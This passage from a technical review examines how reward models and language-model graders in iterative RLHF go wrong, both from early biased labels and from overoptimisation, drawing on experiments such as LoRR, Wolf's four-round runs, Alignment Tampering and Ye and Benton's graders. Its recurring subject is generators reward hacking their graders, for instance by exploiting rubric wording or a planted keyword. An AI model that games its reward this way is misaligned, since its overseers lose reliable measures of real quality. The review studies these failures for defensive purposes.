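where π is the language model under training and π₀ is the reference model. The generator's own weights therefore fit the comparisons, much as a reward model's would.

The team trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for 200 passes on a small first batch of mathematics comparisons, then trained it normally on the rest. Its mathematics scores never reached those of a model trained normally throughout. The overfitting was in the generator, but because reward models are trained with the same loss, the result makes it more plausible that a reward model built from a language model could be affected in the same way. As with the earlier experiment on a simulated robot, 200 passes is an extreme number, and the team did not compare it with 200 passes on a later batch.

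Their remedy, called LoRR, uses each batch three times. Before each pass, it moves some of the weights halfway back to where they started:

θ ← 0.5 θ + 0.5 θ₀

It also mixes the dataset's original answers with newly generated ones, and gradually adds a loss for imitating the best answers. ArmoRM, a fixed reward model, ranks the new answers. Wolf's team took the more drastic step of returning the whole generator to its original weights between rounds.

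On six mathematics benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 26.1% with ordinary DPO, 27.2% with three rounds of DPO on fresh answers, and 28.4% with LoRR. LoRR changes several things at once, so a comparison that varies only the reset is more useful. The halfway reset raised the model's score from 41.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.1% to 37.9% on the harder MATH benchmark. A full reset to the starting weights before each pass gave scores of 38.3% and 35.3%, lower than with no reset.

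Part of LoRR's gain may come from keeping the model close to where it began. Raising the KL penalty in ordinary DPO, without any resets, increased the six-benchmark average to 27.5%, an improvement more than half as large as LoRR's. Both methods would limit overfitting to any batch, early or late.

The team also counted dormant neurons, defined by low variation across words. Under ordinary DPO, the dormant share in the Llama model rose from 7% to 59% in 200 steps. With LoRR, it ended at 17%. They took the rise as a sign that the network was losing its ability to learn. Zhang's team drew the opposite conclusion about dormant neurons in their critic. The two teams defined dormancy differently, but a developer who found many dormant neurons in a reward model could not tell from these studies whether they were a problem.

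None of these four teams reset a reward model that was learning from a generator's samples. Doing so would be a quick test, because retraining on a few thousand stored labels takes little time. If the fresh copy agreed with new true labels better than the old model did, the old weights had overfitted. But the test would miss early-stage bias like that in the first section's chatbot example. A fresh reward model trained on the same labels would learn to score length again, because the error is in the choice of samples.

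### Training a second policy on the finished reward model

Relearning tests the reward model more directly. A policy trained alongside the reward model can behave well even if the final version's scores are poor, because it made its early progress under earlier versions and the final version only has to maintain its behavior. A new policy has to learn everything from the final version.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner. They followed the online procedure of Christiano's team, but used a program to generate the preferences from a known true reward, with some randomness. Knowing the true reward let them score both policies on it.

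Their larger experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot meant to run forwards quickly. The reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. The team varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward model. Samplers that trained longer did better, but the relearners trained on their reward models did worse.

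The likely reason is the mix of samples. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon became good, so most comparisons were between two good runs. With 1 million, the comparisons covered bad, middling and good runs. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the 8-million-step setup overfitted to good running and guided an untrained policy poorly. If so, it was trained on too few samples of the kind such a policy produces, which is almost the reverse of early-stage bias. A developer who responded to a failed relearning test by discarding the early labels could make the problem worse.

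The samplers' results are also weak evidence against lasting harm from early reward errors. With a budget of 8 million steps, a sampler trained for about 160,000 steps per round, compared with 20,000 at the smallest budget. It therefore trained eight times as long on the first reward models, which had learned from few labels, and still finished with higher true reward. HalfCheetah may be too easy a task for such harm to appear, since its true reward is nearly a linear function of the reward model's inputs.

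A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided across the middle by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside half, and the team ran 20 random seeds. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had rarely visited the outside half, so the network's scores there were close to arbitrary, and some were higher than any score inside. The relearners were exact solutions for the learned reward, so poor training could not have caused their failures.

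Averaging five reward networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, removed the failures. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same as before, so evaluating them alone would have shown almost no benefit from the ensemble.

Some relearners beat their samplers, which would happen if the reward model had recovered from an early mistake but the sampler had not. It would also happen if the sampler had explored too little, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

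McKinney's team report averages and spreads but no overall failure rate. The effects also did not appear in every setting. In a smaller 10-by-10 grid, training the sampler for longer did not make the relearners perform worse, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by one standard measure.

The same weakness appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward model learns from demonstrations to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. Older algorithms train the policy fully against each version of the reward model, which repeatedly tests whether a policy can learn from it. Newer ones update both the policy and the reward model in small steps. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that policies retrained on the newer algorithms' reward models were often far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the expert had given the demonstrations.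 This is one argument for training in rounds rather than updating continuously.

Sapora's team got better results by combining a reward ensemble, a more stable loss and random resets of the policy during reward learning. A newly reset policy behaves badly for a while, so the resets may help by giving the reward model more examples of the mistakes an untrained policy makes.

### Repairing a reward that starts out wrong

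Relearning can also go well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) started from hand-written reward functions with known flaws. One, for traffic control, rewarded high average speed, and the automated cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. Another, for giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

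Their method keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction g to add to it. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and refit g to all the simulated preferences so far. The loss keeps g close to zero where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the loss favours lowering the worse behaviour's score over raising the better one's.

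The team then trained new policies, with different random seeds, on the finished rewards for traffic, insulin and a third task, setting pandemic restrictions. All three rewards produced near-optimal policies. Training for longer than in the original runs gave the same or better results on traffic and the pandemic, but performance on insulin eventually deteriorated. The insulin reward failed only under stronger optimisation, which fits overoptimisation better than early-stage bias. These results are averages over only three seeds.

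The contrast with McKinney's experiments is only suggestive, because the two methods differ in several ways. The hand-written reward gives at least a rough score to every situation, including those a policy reaches early in training. Every comparison also includes the reference policy's behaviour, so the data never come only from the latest policy. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that its usefulness depends on which situations it covers, not on how well it performs.

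This work is also evidence on whether an early error can last, because later labels corrected an initial reward that was badly wrong. However, a person designed that reward, so the work tests only whether an error can be corrected, not whether a small first batch causes one. Most of the flawed rewards also overrated bad behaviour, which fresh labels readily expose. The team tested the opposite error in a gridworld where the agent should water tomatoes, with a reward that penalised visits to some of the plants. Their method still reached near-optimal performance, but it needed more preferences than it had for a reward that was too generous. The asymmetry in the previous section predicts this, although the loss was also designed with generous rewards in mind. In the traffic task, one round of labels was enough to repair a reward that gave no credit for speed.

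## Four rounds of RLHF with a reward model retrained each round

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated robots and gridworlds. Wolf and colleagues ran the whole loop on a language model for four rounds and varied what each round inherited from the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model against a reward model trained on people's comparisons, and iterated RLHF repeats this process.

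### The set-up

A large reward model, rather than people, labelled the answers, which made labels cheap and let the team measure the true reward at any point in a run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this setup, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller ones trained on its preference labels. Its experiments kept each small reward model fixed, so they cover a single round.

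Wolf's team started from Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, and trained it to imitate example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for simulating RLHF. This supervised model was the untuned generator. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models that learned from it had 70 million or 160 million.

1. The latest generator answered 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between pairs of answers.
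2. A new reward model trained for five passes over the labels. It always started from the same checkpoint, with a fresh random output layer.
3. The generator trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO. The reward model stayed fixed meanwhile.
4. Every 300 steps, the team scored answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold model.

Most versions ran with eight random seeds. The versions differed in three choices:

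| Inherited from earlier rounds | Options compared |
|---|---|
| Preference labels | The newest round's only; all rounds pooled; an equal sample from every round |
| Reward models | The newest only; the mean or minimum of all rounds' scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Generator | The supervised model; the previous round's final generator; an interpolation between weights |

The KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.0001) that even a KL of 200 took only 0.02 off the score. A KL of 200 is a large change. Answers had at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the tuned generator gave each token it wrote, on a geometric average, at least 2.2 times the probability that the supervised model did. The weak penalty may matter less than it seems, because Gao and colleagues found that a stronger one only made the generator stop earlier along the same curve of gold score against KL, though they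 suspected this depended on their settings.

### The first round's collapse

In round one, the gold score rose at first, but beyond a KL of about 200 it fell steeply and went below zero. In round four, the gold score of generators restarted from the supervised model stayed positive even at high KL, regardless of which labels the team had kept.

A rise and then a fall is what Gao's team had found for a single round. They wrote d for the square root of the KL and fitted the gold score with

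R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The score is back where it started at ln d = a/b, which is e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. A generator therefore loses everything it gained if it goes about seven times as far, in KL, as it should have. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out.

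The first reward model in Wolf's experiment was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, with five passes over them. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tried did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, while four times as much data helped substantially. The 2,000-comparison threshold may not carry over to other models and instructions, and Wolf's first reward model was of some use, since the gold score rose under it.

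The first round had the conditions for early-stage bias, because there were few labels and all of them were on answers from an untuned generator. But the collapse came late in the round, after a long stretch of successful training, which is typical of overoptimisation. The experiment does not show which of the two caused it. A reward model trained on a different 1,000 comparisons might have failed at the same point, in which case the cause was the small number of labels and not the particular ones drawn.

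### Why the gains flattened

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Gao's formula predicts something similar. Suppose a generator covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each and the same a and b throughout. Its total gain is

k · (d/k) · [a − b · ln(d/k)] = d · (a − b · ln d) + b · d · ln k

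The last term is the benefit of retraining. A second round adds 0.69 · b · d, a third 0.41 · b · d, and a fourth 0.29 · b · d.

The match is loose, though. The formula assumes that each round's generator continues from the last, which was the worst arrangement in Wolf's experiment. It also assumes that the reward models never improve, but pooling labels improved them. A simpler explanation is that there is less left to correct once the reward model's score is close to the gold score.

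Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, where they matter most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole spread of scores. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2 · E[k(s, g)]

Here s and s′ are scores from the reward model, g and g′ are scores from the gold model, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The discrepancy is zero if the two models' scores have the same distribution. In every round, it rose again once the generator was producing answers unlike those most recently labeled, and it rose fastest in the first round.

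The discrepancy measure compares the two sets of scores without matching them answer by answer, so a reward model that ranked every answer backwards could still get a discrepancy of zero if its scores were spread symmetrically. This may be why reward models trained only on the newest labels had a consistently low discrepancy in the last round, although the generators trained with them did worse than those trained with reward models that used pooled labels.

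Further rounds would not necessarily converge either. Here, a reward model is stable if tuning a generator against it and retraining on the results gives the same reward model back. A theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model if a small change in the reward model produces a suitably small change in the generator's outputs. Wolf's team point out that this condition generally fails with PPO. By the exact solution in the first section, a difference of 0.001 between two outputs' scores would shift the odds between them about 22,000-fold at β = 0.0001, though real training stops far short of that.

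### Keeping the early labels

Pooling every round's labels gave the best gold scores, and its advantage was clearest at a KL between 50 and 200. The methods' ranking was already visible in round two. Combining successive reward models gave no clear gain over using the newest one, though with 160 million parameters it scored almost as well as pooling the labels.

By round four, the pooled set was four times as large as the newest batch, so its advantage could come entirely from size, and the early labels might still have been slightly harmful. A sampled set helps test this. It included each instruction once, with a label drawn from any of the rounds, so it was no larger than a single batch. In round four, about three quarters of its labels came from earlier rounds, and a quarter came from the untuned generator. Training on this set still worked slightly better than training on only the newest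 labels. Early labels were therefore at least as useful as new ones for a reward model retrained from scratch each round, and discarding them to avoid early-stage bias would have been a mistake here.

It is less obvious that old labels help when the reward model is never restarted, because its weights have already absorbed them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, tested this in a toy problem. The generator's output was a point y in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward was a single peak,

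U(y) = 10 · exp(−0.2 · ‖y − y*‖²)

where y* is the best point. A small neural network learned the reward from five new samples at a time, over 4,000 updates, and kept its weights throughout. The team let it train on the latest 1, 50 or 500 samples, or on everything so far.

When the reward network trained on the full history, which reached 20,000 samples, the generator approached the best point. It did not do so reliably with any shorter memory, even though 500 samples covered the last 100 updates. The network probably stops giving a poor region low scores once it no longer trains on samples from it, so the generator can drift back there. Making the reward network's layers eight times as wide also largely removed the problem, even with only the latest 50 samples. Gauthier and colleagues averaged results over five seeds, and the true reward was simple and free of noise, so the experiment is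 little more than supporting evidence for pooling.

### Keeping the early generator

Restarting the generator from the supervised model in each round was the safest choice. It discards the previous round's training and limits how much the generator can improve, but no alternative performed better.

Generators that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimised in rounds one and two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Generators that restarted from the supervised model and used the same sampling of labels improved every round.

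Wolf's team blame a loss of diversity from the prolonged training. Under the policy-gradient rule from the second section, this loss would be hard to undo, because a good answer that the generator has almost stopped producing gains almost no probability, however highly the new reward model scores it.

The third option was linear interpolation towards initialisation, or LITI. It starts each round from a mixture of two sets of weights, the ones the previous round started with and the ones it ended with:

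start_k = (1 − η) · start_(k−1) + η · end_(k−1)

Setting η = 0 restarts the generator from the supervised model, and setting η = 1 lets it continue unchanged. Interpolated generators improved steadily on average from round to round, but they did not catch up with the restarted ones. Interpolation also did not recover the generator in seeds where it had overoptimised badly.

Expanding the formula suggests why. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the changes in the weights during the first three rounds, round four starts from

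start₄ = supervised weights + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

With interpolation as Wolf's team used it, the retained share of round one's change never shrinks. If round one did damage, a fraction η of that damage remains at the start of round four, unless a later round happens to train it away. The KL penalty doesn't shrink it either, because the penalty measures distance from each round's own starting point. Under the previous section's LoRR method, by contrast, every reset halves an early change.

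Interpolation did better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues think it might match or beat restarting after more rounds, because it keeps some of what the generator has learned. They have not tested beyond four rounds.

### Where the lasting damage was

Each round trained a new reward model from the same checkpoint, so damage could only have carried over through the labels or the generator. Round two best separates these two explanations. Continued and restarted generators had the same kind of first round, so their second reward models learned from the same kind of labels. The generators differed in their starting weights and in the model that the KL penalty compared them to, but the second difference hardly matters at β = 0.0001. The continued generators overoptimised again, so at that stage the damage was in the generator's weights.

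From round three onwards, the labels also differ. A generator that has lost its diversity yields few informative comparisons, so some of the later failure may have come through the reward model after all.

This is the best language-model evidence that a poor early reward model can do lasting harm. Generators that had trained on the first reward model for too long did not recover when better ones replaced it. Two limitations weaken this as evidence of early-stage bias. First, every round ran for the full 6,000 steps, so the continued generators inherited weights from well past their best point. A developer who stopped at the peak might have had no trouble continuing, and Wolf's team stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. Second, no version went on training an old reward model, so the experiment can't show whether its weights would also have retained early errors.

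Gauthier's toy generator also kept its weights through all 4,000 updates, and it still approached the best point when the reward model had the full history. Gauthier and colleagues do describe the same danger, in which the generator has already moved to another region that the labels cover poorly by the time the reward model corrects an overestimate. But their generator was a single point plus random noise, and they set the size of the noise on a schedule, so training could not stop it from exploring, as it can with a language model. This contrast fits the idea that lost diversity made the damage permanent.

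### When the untuned generator is the source of the error

Restarting from the supervised model is safe only if that model is sound. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested a case where it was not. They ran five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model, using the method that had worked best for Wolf's team, which was to pool the labels and restart the generator.

This model had been deliberately trained so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model scored the one with "AI" higher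 in 77% of such pairs. This is like the first section's chatbot example, with a keyword in place of length, and the labels again ranked the answers correctly by quality.

In the first round, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%. It rose about as fast in rounds two and three, more slowly in round four, and stayed mostly low only in round five. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round. So an error that came from the first generator's samples persisted through three rounds of fresh labels, even though each round trained a new reward model and restarted the generator.

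Hahm and colleagues explain the delay by dilution. The tuned generator mentioned AI in almost every answer, so most new pairs contained the word on both sides and taught the reward model nothing about it. They only thinned out the misleading pairs. If no new pair had set an answer with the word against one without it, the misleading share would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by round five. That may not be the whole explanation, because in another of their tests, 5% of such pairs among ordinary ones was enough to produce the bias. (That test picked the best of several answers instead of fine-tuning the generator.)

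Pooling probably prolonged the error here, since the first round's labels contained it. The team didn't try dropping those labels. Early labels helped when they were only out of date, but they are likely to hurt when the first generator's good answers all share an irrelevant feature.

Much of this bias came from the generator rather than the reward model. When Hahm's team picked the best of up to 16 answers using independent reward models that penalized the keyword, the share mentioning AI still rose, because the good answers contained it. To isolate the reward model's part, they trained new reward models on the skewed labels and used them to tune two generators without this bias. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. So a reward error learned from one generator's samples did pass to a different generator, but it had much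 less effect on its own. The team acknowledge that it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between a keyword and quality.

### How far the results reach

The generators in Wolf's experiment were tiny by current standards, but this may matter less than it seems. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL in both, with a similar gap between the proxy and gold scores. However, both generators had more than 410 million parameters and neither trained for more than one round, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger generator recovers more easily from an overoptimised state.

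The labels were also unusually clean, because a gold model always labels the same comparison the same way. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so a first batch of 1,000 human comparisons would be noisier. That noise should make early reward errors larger and pooling more valuable.

The biggest difference is that this experiment retrained the reward model in rounds instead of updating it continuously. Each reward model stayed fixed for 6,000 steps, long enough for the generator to degrade badly before any new label arrived. The experiment therefore doesn't answer the first section's question of which arrangement is more vulnerable to early errors.

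The team also did not run the experiment proposed in the second section, which varies only the first batch, though it would be feasible at this scale. Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on a single A100 graphics processor, plus about 18 hours to score the results. Ten different first batches with three seeds each would need roughly 1,600 processor-hours.

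## Language-model graders updated from expert feedback during training

Wolf's reward models had at most 160 million parameters, and the first was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. A large language model can grade answers from a developer's scoring instructions without such training, so its first scores should be much better. Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether such a grader can serve as the reward model for a long training run if an expert occasionally corrects it. A stronger language model acted as the expert and supplied the true reward.

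### Short stories and research plans

In one task, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. The expert, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a critique of each story and then scored it from 0 to 100. Its instructions were to insist on logical coherence and discourage clichés and philosophical musing. In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read a proposal for AI alignment research and was asked to plan the best first experiment that would take one researcher about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher.

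The generator trained on scores from a cheaper, weaker grader. In the story task, it wrote eight stories on each topic, and the training algorithm compared each story's score with the average of the eight. The difference, adjusted for the spread of the scores, is called the story's advantage. Training makes stories with positive advantages more likely. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty in this task.

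They measured success by the performance gap recovered. If S is the average expert score of a generator's outputs, this is

(S after training on the grader − S before training) / (S after training on the expert − S before training)

If the untrained model's stories average 40, and training raises that average to 60 with the expert's scores but to 50 with the grader's, the grader has recovered 50% of the gap. A grader that kept its original instructions throughout recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on research plans.

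### Rewriting the instructions or retraining the grader

Expert feedback can be used to correct a grader by changing its prompt and not its weights. In one version, a language model read outputs scored by both the weak grader and the expert, looked for differences in their judgement, and wrote a new rubric listing criteria and how to score each. In another, the grader saw some expert-graded answers to the same prompt as examples. Ye and Benton monitored training for overoptimisation. When it appeared, they collected fresh expert feedback, updated the grader's prompt and resumed training.

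Prompt updates recovered up to 35% of the gap in both tasks. They used up to 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training on the expert for stories, and up to 30 times fewer for research plans. The uncorrected grader had recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans, so the updates improved only the stories. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to score.

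The other way is to fine-tune the grader to reproduce the expert's full response, including the critique and the reasoning behind the score. This worked much better but needed many more expert judgements.

| Task and setting | First batch | Generator steps between updates | New judgements per update | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | about 80% |
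| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

The generator wrote 64 stories per step, or 32,000 in 500 steps. After a first batch of 3,000 judgements, the ultra-light setting added 1,500 at each update, less than 5% of the number of stories the grader scored between updates. Training in the two lighter story settings became unstable in later rounds, which accounts for most of their shortfall. Ye and Benton kept the same training settings across experiments for comparability, and think tuning them might have prevented the instability.

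In a variant called context distillation, the grader saw the expert's written feedback on a story and produced its own assessment. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the feedback, then trained the grader to produce the rest without seeing the feedback. With 3,000 first judgements and 1,500 per update, this also recovered about 80% of the gap, whether or not the feedback included the expert's numerical score. A human expert could therefore give only written comments.

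### Estimating the gain from one step

Ye and Benton also asked whether a developer could tell how good a grader is without training a generator on it. Write π(y|x) for the probability of output y given prompt x, R for the expert's score, and A for the advantage computed from the grader's scores. If one training step changes each probability by Δπ, the generator's average expert score J changes by

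ΔJ = E over prompts of [Σ Δπ(y|x) · R(x, y)]

where the sum runs over outputs. Suppose the step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage and its current probability, so that Δπ ≈ η · π · A for some small η. Substituting this gives

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R · A]

The expected gain is therefore proportional to the average product of the expert's score and the grader's advantage. Because advantages average zero for each prompt, subtracting the expert's average score for that prompt from R changes nothing. The average product is then a covariance between the expert's advantages and the grader's. Dividing by the two standard deviations for each prompt, and averaging over prompts, gives the advantage correlation:

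ρ = E over prompts of [E(A_expert · A) / (σ_expert · σ_grader)]

Ye and Benton use ρ to measure how well a grader agrees with the expert. They compute it within prompts because training only compares outputs for the same prompt. A grader could correlate with the expert across prompts only because both give higher scores to stories on certain topics, and this correlation would not help the generator write a better story on any of those topics. Measuring ρ with little noise takes about 1,000 samples.

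### How a positive correlation can mislead

Suppose a generator writes four stories equally often. The grader scores them 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the expert scores them 30, 60, 70 and 50. Training shifts probability exponentially towards the stories with higher grader scores. Because the two sets of scores are positively correlated (0.53), the first training step raises the average expert score. That average climbs from 52.5 to about 55, then falls below its starting value towards 50, the expert's score for the story the grader scores highest.

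In this invented case, a developer who kept measuring the correlation on the generator's current output would see it turn negative just as the expert's average score began to fall. In real runs, there was often no such warning. Ye and Benton found that the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's score was dropping, and even then their estimates overwhelmingly predicted gains. An estimate computed from the model's actual gradients did predict one drop, at step 560, but greatly underestimated its size. One explanation they offer is that losses are more abrupt than gains, because incoherence, hallucination or excessive length can suddenly ruin a story.

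The correlation was more useful for comparing graders, since among those built in similar ways, the ones with higher correlations were the better choice. All of them agreed less with the expert as the generator trained, and agreement tended to fall faster for graders that were easier to exploit.

A simple model of the grader suggests one reason for the decline. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a language-model judge's score as the true reward T, plus a bias B towards features such as length, plus random noise. If the noise is unrelated to both, the first-order argument above gives the two rates of change, up to a common factor:

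- true reward: Var(T) + Cov(T, B)
- bias: Var(B) + Cov(T, B)

An untuned generator's stories may differ greatly in quality but little in the features that the grader overrates. Var(T) then accounts for most of the variance in scores, so the grader agrees closely with the expert. Once the stories are all of similar quality, most of the differences in score may come from B, even though the grader's bias has not changed.

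High agreement on the first batch is therefore weak evidence that a grader will remain accurate later. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this problem in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward need only correlate with the true reward on samples from the starting policy, and hacking occurs whenever optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under that policy. A reward for average speed, like the flawed traffic reward in the third section, fits the definition because higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes under typical human driving.

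### A small first batch made the grader worse

When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story grader on a small number of expert judgements, it agreed with the expert less than it had before. Agreement recovered as they added samples and passes over the data, and eventually rose well above the original level. They recommend a large first batch of 1,000 to 10,000 samples or more. The 20,000 judgements used in the heavy setting would have been enough to train directly on the expert for about 310 steps.

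This error comes close to the definition of early-stage bias, because it was in the reward model and more samples from the same untuned generator removed it. It is unclear, though, whether the error was systematic. The grader may have come to prefer the wrong kind of story, or it may have become a less competent judge while learning to imitate how another model writes assessments. A consistent preference would push the generator in one direction, while random mistakes would mostly slow it down.

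The experiment also doesn't show how such a grader would have affected the generator, because Ye and Benton finished training the grader on the large first batch before using its scores. If a developer instead updated a grader continuously from the first few dozen labels, the generator could train for a while on scores from a grader worse than the one the developer started with.

In another experiment, similar to the relearning test from the third section, they trained a fresh generator against each of the fine-tuned story graders from successive rounds. Training against the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untuned generator's stories, did not recover the full gap, but training against the graders from rounds two and three did.

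All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the start of training. The later graders agreed better only on stories generated after several hundred steps. The first grader was therefore noticeably weaker only on stories from later in training than those it had learned from, which looks more like overoptimisation than early-stage bias. The later graders had also learned from more judgements, so their advantage may have come partly from the amount of data rather than from where it was sampled.

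The later graders could still guide an untrained generator, unlike some of the reward models in McKinney's experiments. One plausible reason is that the large first batch gave every grader thousands of examples of an untrained generator's output.

### When fresh feedback was not enough

Ye and Benton also trained a scalar reward model, which outputs a number without first writing a critique. They trained it only on the expert's scores, using as many judgements as in the heavy setting. Each update sharply improved its agreement with the expert on the generator's current stories, but within 200 steps the generator was overoptimising against it again. The graders trained on full critiques were much more robust.

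The failure recurred after every update, so early samples can't explain it. The scalar model had plenty of labels, including recent ones, and it had corrected its errors on the current stories before the generator's new outputs exposed others. The critiques may have helped because they give the reasons for a score, which would make it harder to learn the wrong feature. Alternatively, writing out an assessment before scoring may make any grader less likely to reward bad outputs. The comparison changes both factors, so it can't separate their effects.

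Graders with updated prompts generally did not regain the agreement they had at step 0, even just after an update, and Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse. In the research-plan task, where overoptimisation was more sudden, extra rounds with either method often did not raise agreement meaningfully, although fine-tuning still recovered the whole gap.

Prompt updates may have failed because the weak grader lacked the skill to judge the later outputs, whatever its instructions. They may also have failed because the generator continued from its previous weights after each update, which left generators unable to recover in Wolf's experiment. Restarting the generator's training with a prompt-updated grader from late in the run would help distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

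Rewriting a grader's instructions can work better than this. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did so at every training step, comparing the generator's work with a strong reference answer that GPT-4.1 had written in advance. A language-model judge checks whether the highest-scoring answer to each prompt meets the criteria in substance or merely exploits their wording. If the answer exploits the wording, the judge rewrites the faulty criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that violates a prohibition scores zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between this answer and the reference into a sharper criterion. The generator then trains on the revised criteria.

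In Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, only this method kept improving its win rate against GPT-4.1's answers for all 300 steps. Two of its features are relevant to early errors. The judge can correct a criterion before the generator trains on it, and it concentrates on the answers that would otherwise receive the most reward. But the judge was ten times the size of the generator, and the 300-step run was shorter than a single round in Ye and Benton's story experiments. The result therefore doesn't show that frequent updates alone would have fixed the prompt-updated graders.

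Developers can also make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no loophole raises the reward every time. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on a set of difficult health questions and 7% on research questions. The gains are modest, but the method needs no expert feedback during training.

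### One or two runs per method

Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds. The differences between methods were large compared with the variation between runs, so the advantage of fine-tuning over prompt updates is probably real. The difference between 35% and 39% on research plans is much less certain.

Runs that used identical data but different seeds also varied significantly, so the experiment proposed in the second section would need more than one or two runs per first batch in this setup. The judgements of a model playing the expert are simpler than a human expert's preferences, and training a grader on real experts could take quite a different number of samples.

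## Image and molecule generators that learn their reward from few queries

Ye and Benton's graders could judge stories passably before receiving any expert labels. Laboratories often start without such a grader. For example, a team that wants a brighter fluorescent protein may have a diffusion model that generates plausible proteins, but no measurements of how brightly they glow. Each measurement, or query, requires an experiment. The team then trains its first reward model on a few hundred samples from the untuned generator.

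Uehara and colleagues designed their method, SEIKO, for this setting. Each round has four steps.

1. The current diffusion model generates a batch of samples. In round one, this is the pretrained model.
2. Developers query the true reward of each sample and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. They refit two functions on all the data so far: a reward model r̂, and an uncertainty estimate g that is high for outputs unlike those already labelled.
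4. They fine-tune the generator p, without new queries, to maximise

E[r̂(x) + g(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p_pre) − β · KL(p ‖ p_prev)

Here p_pre is the pretrained model and p_prev is the generator from the previous round.

### A bonus for outputs with few labels

The term g is an optimism bonus. The theory requires it to be at least as large as the reward model's error on every feasible output, so that r̂ + g is never below the true reward. This guards against underestimates, which otherwise persist because the generator stops producing the outputs that would expose them. The bonus does not prevent overestimates and can enlarge them, so SEIKO relies on the next round of queries to reduce them.

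If the reward model is a weighted sum of features φ(x), the bonus is

g(x) = c · min(1, √[φ(x)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ φ(x)])

where Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over all labelled outputs, I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive constant and c sets the scale. If every output had a feature of its own, the square root would reduce to 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of times that output has been labelled. With λ = 1, an output with no labels gets a bonus of c, and one with 99 labels gets a tenth of that.

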